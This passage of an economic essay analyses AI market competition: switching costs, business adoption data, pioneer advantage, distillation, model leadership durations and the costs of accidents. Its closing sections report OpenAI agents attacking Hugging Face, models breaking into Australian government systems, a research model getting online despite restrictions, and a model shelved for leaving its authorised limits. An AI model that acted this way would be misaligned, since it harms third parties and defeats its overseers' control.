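These customers more likely stayed because Claude suited their work than because they were locked in, since on OpenRouter, moving to Google takes no more effort than moving to a newer Claude. Demirer and colleagues also attribute their staying to differences between the products. That preference is good for Anthropic, but unlike a switching cost, it can disappear with a rival's next release. The comparison before and after the launch assumes that nothing else affected demand in those weeks.

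OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Most develop apps, many work at young companies, nearly half of their recent use was for programming, and they chose a service that makes switching easy. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that use models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter to about half. Most of those companies still put over 90% of their use on a single model, which suggests they were trying the others out. However, OpenAI made nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time, so a company that used three models may have had only one supplier.

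Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see which suppliers its customers pay. According to Inc. Russia, Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 American companies, which use digital tools more than most companies do, and the data may miss free use and employees' personal subscriptions. In spring 2026, 52% of the companies that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, though some of them presumably kept paying the old vendor.

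The overlap seems to have lasted. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 44.8% of companies paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both, which is at least half of those paying either. Kharazian also found that 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), up from 4.1% a month earlier. Routing services, which offer many developers' models on one platform, don't explain much of the overlap. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that only 5.8% of companies that spent money on AI in June used one, and nearly all of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

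OpenAI led Anthropic among businesses in January 2026, with 35.9% of companies to Anthropic's 19.5%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), but by April it was behind. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's share in October 2026 was the same as a year earlier, while Anthropic's had risen from 16.6% to 44.8%. Some companies must have left OpenAI as others joined, but many kept OpenAI and started paying Anthropic as well. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* originally gave lower figures for October 2025, so Ramp appears to have revised its series, and the spring and autumn numbers aren't strictly comparable.

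The number of companies using a supplier is also a poor measure of its revenue. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies in the data. The median company in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spends $16.32. If each had 100 employees, switching to a supplier that is 10% cheaper would save the first about $100,000 a month, enough to pay several engineers to rebuild its connections. The second would save $163 a month, which would hardly justify an afternoon's work. The suppliers' biggest customers therefore have the most to gain by leaving, although they probably also have the most agents to rebuild.

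A supplier might use long contracts to keep these large customers. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian says that, from what businesses have told him, the contracts are not very restrictive, customers have more bargaining power, and suppliers must offer discounts to get a commitment to spend more. His evidence is hearsay rather than a count of contracts, but the discounts resemble the first year of Klemperer's model, when suppliers give away their later profit to win the customer.

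Prices also look more like the first year than the second. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers bill for, fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by about September. It dropped another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. The average fell partly because companies made cheaper models the default for their staff, and suppliers' own costs may have fallen too, so some customers may still be paying a premium. But OpenAI and Anthropic were announcing price cuts, which suggests they thought their customers could leave.

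### Consumers and ChatGPT's early start

ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers much better. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, compares seven assistants' phone apps worldwide between May 2023 and December 2025, using estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. The figures leave out desktop use and business contracts.

| Phone apps, December 2025 | Daily users | Share of daily users | Daily users as a share of monthly users | App revenue per user per year |
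|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 390 million | about 79% | 43.5% | about $9 |
| Gemini | over 60 million | about 12.5% | 17% | about $0.60 |
| Claude | about 2.5 million | about 0.5% | 19.5% | about $28 |

Google can offer Gemini to a very large number of people through Android and its other products, but on a given day only about one in six of the app's monthly users opens it, compared with more than two in five for ChatGPT. Distribution evidently gets people to try an assistant without getting them to use it regularly.

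ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79% over the period, while its number of daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. This looks like the example in which 50 newcomers go to a rival, except that ChatGPT didn't raise its price. New users had more assistants to choose from.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 15 launches of new models and found little sign that the launches took users from rivals. Total daily users rose by an average of 13.7% in the 30 days after a launch. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3. On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use without reducing use of other models.

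Cohen and colleagues call this only a correlation, because some launches came close together and press coverage may have drawn people to every assistant. A launch could also slow a rival's growth without reducing its number of users. For example, ChatGPT might grow by 6% in a month instead of 10% because some newcomers choose Claude.

ChatGPT can't owe its present size mainly to people who signed up when there was little else to choose. It reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in November 2022, before Google or Anthropic had opened an assistant to the general public. OpenAI now claims 1.2 billion weekly users, so even if all of those first 100 million are still there, they make up only about 8% of the total. Nearly everyone else joined when they could have chosen another assistant. Name recognition probably explains more of ChatGPT's present size.

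There is also some evidence of habit. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 survey responses from chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, all got satisfaction ratings between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5, although more than twice as many people used ChatGPT as either of the others. The 100 ChatGPT users who had started with it gave it an average of 4.16, compared with 2.82 from the 39 who had tried another assistant first.

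Awan and colleagues suspect an anchoring effect, in which people judge assistants by the first one they got used to. The gap is large, but it could also reflect who is in each group. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left and so be missing from the group of 100, while some of the 39 may already have a favourite and use ChatGPT only when that one falls short. Following the same people over time would help separate the effect of habit from these differences between the groups.

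The survey also found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible. That conclusion goes too far, because someone can easily open Gemini now and then for years while keeping all her projects in ChatGPT. The sample also leans heavily towards enthusiasts, since about four in five used AI daily and many worked in technology. People who have one assistant and no interest in a second are unlikely to answer a Reddit survey about chatbots.

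Asking users how they would respond to a price rise gives a better idea of what a supplier could charge. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 30 would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would go to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. If all 69 had been paying $20 a month and the 15 moved to OpenAI's $8 Go plan, OpenAI's monthly revenue from the group would fall from $1,380 to about $870, with about $750 of that coming from users who kept their plan. People often threaten to leave and then don't, so the real loss would probably be smaller. Still, only 14 of the 69 said they would go to a competitor, which suggests that paying users are more attached to ChatGPT than you would expect from how many people use several assistants.

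Switching is probably easier for a consumer than for a company with agents to rebuild, yet consumers have switched less, likely because they have little to gain. Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay, and someone who pays nothing can't save money by leaving. Businesses that spend millions have a strong reason to compare suppliers.

ChatGPT's hold on consumers may therefore be weaker than its market share suggests. Users who stay because it is free and good enough may leave if OpenAI starts charging them. OpenAI has been preparing to show ads to free users, which would earn money from them without charging them. But they will put up with ads only while the ads bother them less than getting used to another assistant would.

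## How followers catch up, and how long a lead lasts

Business researchers have studied for decades how long early leads last in other industries, and their answers depend heavily on which companies they count.

### Pioneers outside AI

Most studies before the 1990s found that pioneers did very well. Many relied on PIMS, a database of company surveys in which pioneers had an average market share of about 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage* that companies that had gone out of business couldn't answer a survey. They also noted that the companies that did answer decided for themselves whether they were pioneers, and 52% of those in PIMS said they were.

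Golder and Tellis worked instead from books and magazines, many of them written when the products were new. They studied 50 kinds of product, from video recorders to chewing gum, and could trace the pioneer's record in 36. They defined the pioneer as the first company to sell the product, and counted it as a failure if it had stopped selling the product under the original brand. They also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

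| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Failed | left out | 47% | 8% |
| Still led the market | almost half | 11% | 53% |

Failures explain about half of the difference in market share. The surviving pioneers averaged 19%, and counting the failures as zero lowers the average to 10%. Much of the rest probably comes from mistaking successful latecomers for pioneers. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years before. Among products launched after the Second World War, the median pioneer led its market for only five years.

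Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders because they were already ahead, while the pioneers include companies that went first and failed, so the comparison makes waiting look better than it is.

Lieberman and Montgomery also object to how Golder and Tellis defined some markets. Golder and Tellis call Xerox a follower in copiers, but Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. An AI company could likewise count as a pioneer or a latecomer, depending on whether the market is defined as chatbots or coding agents.

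The failure rate is also a poor measure of profit. A critic of the study told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that 47% was too high, because many start-ups go out of business by selling themselves at a profit. Golder and Tellis measured market share rather than profit, so they accept that some failed pioneers may have earned a good return.

Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, measured profit and found that pioneers earned more than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years but less after that, because their disadvantage in costs was larger than their advantage in sales in the long run. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little over time could together keep pioneers ahead permanently. This study also used PIMS, which leaves out pioneers that failed, so the early years may look more profitable than they were.

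A twelve-year lead would be plenty for an AI company, but followers in most industries now arrive much sooner. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–86. The economist Edwin Mansfield, whom they also cite, found that imitators could copy a patented product for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they had copied 60% of such products within four years.

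Followers do especially well where the technology keeps improving. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often in markets where later entrants got better technology. They also did worse where buyers cared more about quality, and better where buyers cared more about variety. AI models improve within months and most buyers want the more capable one, so AI looks like a hard market for pioneers.

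A follower can also wait until the other things its product needs are ready. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of companies that make machines for printing computer chips. Those that moved first into a new generation of machines were unsuccessful if other companies were still struggling to make the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines required.

But arriving late isn't an advantage by itself. Kellogg Insight's *The second mover advantage* notes that pioneers get more repeat purchases and more from their marketing than latecomers with nothing new to offer.

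### How Netscape lost its lead

A rich follower can overcome a large lead, as happened to Netscape. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) compares Netscape with today's AI companies. Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and three quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months. Navigator improved on an earlier browser, Mosaic, so Netscape was an early leader rather than a pioneer, and early leaders rarely fail.

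Microsoft didn't take browsers seriously until May 1995, and the first versions of its browser, Internet Explorer, were poor. It then improved Internet Explorer, gave it away with Windows and restricted the distribution of Netscape's browser, Navigator. Estimates on the US Department of Justice's website (2006) show Navigator's share of browser use falling from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from around 5% to 36%.

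The judge in the antitrust case that followed, Thomas Penfield Jackson (1999), found that by late 1996 the average user couldn't see much difference between the two browsers. In his findings, which HackerNoon republished as *How did Microsoft get ahead of the competition*, he concluded that users would probably not have switched on such a scale if Internet Explorer had not caught up. Internet Explorer never became better than Navigator, but matching it was enough because Microsoft could charge nothing and rely on income from Windows, while Netscape had to earn back what it spent on its browser.

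The government won its case, so Netscape might have kept its lead for longer against a rival that obeyed the law. Netscape's shareholders still owned a valuable company, which AOL agreed to buy in November 1998 for shares worth $4.2 billion.

Google's position is similar to Microsoft's. It was slow to respond to ChatGPT, and it can use its profits from search to pay for Gemini. But an extra copy of a browser costs almost nothing, while every request to an AI model uses computing power, so giving AI away is far more expensive. Chan and colleagues add that many people use several assistants, which makes it less likely that one company will take the whole market.

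### How AI developers catch up

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, in 2017. OpenAI built ChatGPT on it and reached the mass market before Google did. The leading developers now publish much less about how they train their models, but rivals can still learn from their products. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, within months of its introduction.

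Followers also gain know-how by hiring, sometimes a whole team at once. In 2024 Microsoft paid the startup Inflection $650 million in a licensing deal and hired most of its staff. Chan and colleagues expect companies' positions to change faster in AI than they did in browsers, partly because so much of a leading company's knowledge is held by employees who can leave.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to answer similarly. The follower benefits from the leader's research without repeating the trial and error behind it, often at a fraction of the original cost. But it needs a decent model to start with, and copying usually brings it closer to the leader rather than past it.

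Leading developers forbid competitors from distilling their models and try to detect violations, but they can't prevent distillation completely while they sell the models' answers to the public. Selling a model more widely earns the leader more money but also lets followers learn more from it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and adapt it. A company that could not afford to train such a model from scratch can download one and improve it. Other companies can sell access to the model without having paid to develop it, and competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of running it.

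A follower that starts later also needs less computing power to match an existing model. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that starts 16 months after the leader needs about a quarter as much.

Prices for users have fallen even faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the price of a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. A million tokens from such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. A leader can't keep charging the same price for the same ability, so it has to keep releasing better models.

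### How long the best model stays ahead

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for a model's general ability. Its scores and release dates show which model led at each point up to late May 2026.

| Highest-scoring model | Developer | Released | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 84 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 103 |
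| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | still ahead on 28 May |

The eight models that lost the lead had held it for 372 days in total, an average of six to seven weeks each. But OpenAI often replaced its own model, and it was ahead on 306 of those days. Some of the changes of lead may not be real. For example, Grok 4 scored 147.43 to o3's 147.27, and the margins of error are several points wide.

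No Anthropic model ranked first in this period, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers and revenue. A general score can miss the abilities that customers pay most for, such as programming.

Epoch estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better, allowing for statistical error. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is no sign that open-weight models have been closing the gap.

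A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The real lag may be longer than Epoch's estimate of four months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers prepare more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months. It also warns that people running private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, which may make those models perform worse than they should. Epoch AI's *Open-weight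 models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test that requires reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

Open-weight models can now do much more commercially useful work than they could at the start of 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. By August 2026, they thought two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Anthropic still took in $17 billion that quarter, so many customers were evidently willing to pay for a model a few months ahead.

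### What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose a lead brings in extra profit of *m* a month for *L* months, compared with what the company would make if its rivals were level. Later profit is worth less than profit today, so discount it at a rate of *r* a month. Adding up the discounted profit gives:

- value of the lead = ∫₀ᴸ *m*e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *m*(1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r*

With *m* at $100 million and *r* at 1%, the formula gives these values:

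| Length of lead | Value today |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks (1.5 months) | $149 million |
| 4 months | $392 million |
| 3 years | $3.02 billion |
| Forever | $10 billion |

Discounting barely matters for a short lead, so the lead is worth nearly *m* times *L*. A company that paid an extra $500 million to arrive four months before its rivals would lose more than $100 million despite winning the race.

Cheap imitation further reduces the leader's advantage. If the leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower can copy it for 65% of that, the follower saves $350 million. Assuming that both earn the same after the follower catches up, the four-month lead leaves the leader $42 million better off than the follower, and the six-week lead leaves it $201 million worse off.

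The extra profit probably shrinks in stages. Another closed developer might catch up after six weeks, and open-weight models after six months. If the extra profit is $100 million a month for the first six weeks and $40 million a month for the rest of the six months, the whole lead is worth about $322 million. It could be worth more if switching costs keep customers paying after rivals have caught up.

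A developer can also win one short lead after another. If it is ahead half the time indefinitely, its leads are worth about $5 billion in total, half as much as a permanent lead. But it has to pay for each one, and if each four-month lead costs an extra $500 million, it loses money every time.

### Whether AI research can make a lead grow

These calculations assume that followers eventually catch up. They might not if the leader uses its AI to speed up its research, because that research would produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

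Whether it grows depends on how fast the leader's advantage compounds and how fast its knowledge spreads. Let *G* be the lead, measured in points of ability. Each month, the leader's better AI adds a fraction *a* to the lead, while followers close a fraction *d* of it by copying, hiring and the other routes. Then:

- monthly change in the lead = (*a* − *d*)*G*

The gap widens if compounding (*a*) outpaces diffusion (*d*). Epoch found open-weight models about 8 points behind closed ones. Suppose a leader starts with a lead of that size and followers close 15% of the current lead each month. If the leader's AI adds 5% to the lead each month, it falls to 2.3 points in a year. If the AI adds 20%, the lead grows to 14.4 points. Nobody has measured either rate well, so these percentages are only illustrative.

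Followers use AI in their research too, and they can often buy the leader's, so only the extra speed that the leader gets from having better AI counts towards *a*. If everyone's research becomes twice as fast, *a* may not change.

A leader may also gain ground for reasons unrelated to its AI, such as having more chips. If these add *k* points to its lead each month, while AI-assisted research increases the lead by a share *a* and followers' copying reduces it by a larger share *d*, the lead settles at *k*/(*d* − *a*). With *k* at 0.8, *d* at 15% and *a* at 5%, the lead would be 8 points. If *a* rose to 10%, it would be 16. AI-assisted research could therefore double a lead even while followers copied fast enough to keep it from growing without limit.

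In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It found no sustained doubling of research speed.

Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would be about 35% faster. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Claude may also help with work it doesn't lead, but researchers with more ideas still have to wait for chips to test them on.

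If nothing leaked, a company whose research was 35% faster would gain about four months a year on a rival without AI assistance, which is as long as Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag. But Anthropic's rivals also have AI assistance, and knowledge does leak.

Research may not keep accelerating, because easy improvements run out. Progress keeps speeding up by itself only if each improvement helps future research more than the harder remaining problems slow it down. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past rates of progress that this self-sustaining acceleration could happen once AI has automated AI research. The argument relies on estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and that rate could be quite different when AI does most of the work.

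Even then, a follower could start the same acceleration a few months later. Its lag in months might stay the same while the gap in ability grew. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a leader that is four months ahead has 26% more of it than the follower. If it doubles every four months, the same leader has twice as much. Faster progress can therefore make a short lead matter more, even if it doesn't make the lead last longer.

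The leader could also slow its followers by keeping its best model for its own research, since they can't distil a model they can't use. It would give up the revenue from selling that model in the hope of a longer lead. Outsiders might not notice for some time, because Epoch can only score models with enough public test results.

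## What accidents and lost reputation cost the front-runner

A developer that rushes to get a few months ahead has less time to test its models, so it is more likely to have a serious accident. Whether rushing still benefits the developer depends on how much it raises the risk of such an accident and how much of the damage the developer has to pay for.

### How an accident costs the developer money

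After an accident, customers may leave or demand a discount to stay. If the developer is publicly traded, its share price may fall, making it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid partly in shares. Some employees may also leave because they no longer trust the management. Victims can sue, and regulators can fine the developer or revoke its permission to operate. The developer may also have to stop work while it investigates the accident, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

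Anthropic warned investors about many of these risks before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing are about risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic said its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also said people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also lists the reputation of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, among the risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so a long list isn't good evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen.

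One risk to the front-runner is an accident at another developer. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could turn the public against the whole industry and bring in sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm. A careful developer therefore bears some of the consequences of a careless one's accidents, as do members of the public, like the pedestrians in the Volkswagen example.

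The company that built a model may also escape the blame. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose, distinguishes between the organisation that provides an AI system and the one that deploys it. If a bank's chatbot gives bad advice, customers will probably complain to the bank and may never learn whose model it uses. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found only 48 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, that the organisation allegedly responsible had publicly acknowledged. However, the database's editors didn't start marking such responses until 2023 and may have missed some.

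### The break-even rule

Suppose that launching a model a month early earns a developer $2 billion and raises the chance of a serious accident by 5 percentage points. Write *g* for the gain from launching early, *q* for the added chance of an accident and *C* for what the accident would cost the developer. Then:

- expected profit from haste = *g* − *qC*
- haste loses money if *C* is greater than *g*/*q*

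Here *g*/*q* is $2 billion divided by 0.05, or $40 billion, so launching early loses money on average only if the accident would cost the company more than that. If the accident would cost $30 billion, launching early still makes $500 million on average.

| Gain from launching a month early | Added chance of an accident | Break-even cost of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 percentage point | $200 billion |
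| $2 billion | 5 percentage points | $40 billion |
| $2 billion | 20 percentage points | $10 billion |
| $100 million | 5 percentage points | $2 billion |

The last row uses the monthly profit from the earlier example of a temporary lead. When a lead is worth that little, a much smaller accident is enough to make rushing a mistake.

The added chance of an accident from releasing a month early is hard to estimate. It should include only accidents that another month of work would have prevented. If the developer would have missed the flaw anyway, waiting only postpones the accident. A developer that puts the added chance at 1 percentage point when it is really 5 will underestimate the expected loss from these accidents by a factor of five.

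The rule also leaves out everyone else's losses. Suppose the accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $30 billion. Launching early costs the developer $1.5 billion on average and earns it $2 billion, so it goes ahead, even though everyone else loses $3.5 billion on average. A company also can't lose more than it has, so a startup worth $10 billion might take a risk that would be foolish for Google.

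### Bard

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In a promotional demonstration, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake two days later, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. CNBC reported that Google employees had called the announcement rushed and botched.

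Alphabet's $100 billion loss was well above the $40 billion in the example, but by May its shares were worth more than before the mistake. The wrong answer probably caused only part of the fall, since Microsoft had shown a version of its search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and investors were worried that Google was falling behind.

In 2024, within a month of renaming Bard to Gemini, Google had to stop it from generating pictures of people because some were historically absurd. Alphabet's value fell by about $90 billion in a day, but the company recovered, as it had after the Bard mistake. Gemini has since led Epoch AI's ranking more than once, and Alphabet's value passed $4 trillion in January 2026, roughly three times what it was before the Bard mistake. Google had plenty of money from search to keep improving its models, and neither mistake gave a regulator a reason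 to stop it.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, didn't recover from an accident in October 2023. That August, California had allowed Cruise and its rival, Alphabet's Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She suffered serious injuries.

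Cruise's staff made matters worse by playing officials a video of the accident without telling them about the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its employees in December.

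Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete reports, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false one. These fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding robotaxis. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident may not have been the only reason. Still, Cruise had lost more than a year, and by then Waymo was providing over 150,000 paid rides a week. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026.

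Waymo has had accidents too. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted the federal regulator the same day. The regulator opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating. The injuries were much less serious than in the Cruise accident, so it is hard to know how much Waymo's openness helped.

Investors valued Cruise at about $30 billion in 2021. Even losing the whole company would have been a smaller loss than the $40 billion at which rushing is no longer profitable in the example.

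### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI had the most widely reported AI accident of 2026. In July, about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities. The agents accessed five Hugging Face customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or its own services.

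Hugging Face chose not to sue. Instead, its CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI's models had also entered several Australian government websites without permission during training in June. In the most serious case, an experimental model took internal files and login details from a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said the model did not reach patient records. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities sooner. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations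 about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These incidents slowed OpenAI down. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks it stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model that should have had no internet access got online, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

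OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In October, OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work such as processing invoices.

The August and September pauses add up to about 25 days. If being a month ahead is worth $2 billion, losing 25 days costs about $1.7 billion. That figure overstates the cost of the pauses, because much of OpenAI's other work continued, but it leaves out what OpenAI lost by shelving Astra. A developer that cuts a month of testing to launch early can easily lose most of that month after an accident.

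On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, two months after announcing an investigation. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

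Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the defendants would together owe $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could produce a far larger sum. He also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and stop the practices behind them. An order that restricted testing for months could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. But California has reason to be careful, because the state benefits from AI investment. The L.A. Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

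### Whether OpenAI's customers and investors reacted

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers. Its revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, nearly all of which came after the breach. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of its weekly users, paid for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. The quarter as a whole works out at $40 billion a year, so sales were still rising two months after the breach.

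OpenAI might have grown even faster without the incidents. It had released better models and cut its prices, which could have hidden the loss of some worried customers. The third quarter also ended before California sued.

The incidents' effect on OpenAI's valuation is harder to judge. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November, but it had wanted $1.4 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that it had also raised only about $15 billion of the $30 billion it wanted. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links the reduced goals to a fall in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres, and possible new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. It doesn't mention the incidents. But if they caused even 27% of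 the $150 billion shortfall, they cost OpenAI's shareholders about $40 billion.

The incidents may have hurt OpenAI indirectly by making voters more afraid of AI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI helped bring about the Democrats' midterm victory, which made investors worry about a slowdown. Any such effect would have hit every AI company, including those with no incidents. Voters also had other reasons to dislike data centres, and nobody has separated the effect of those reasons from the effect of the incidents.

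### Anthropic's disclosures

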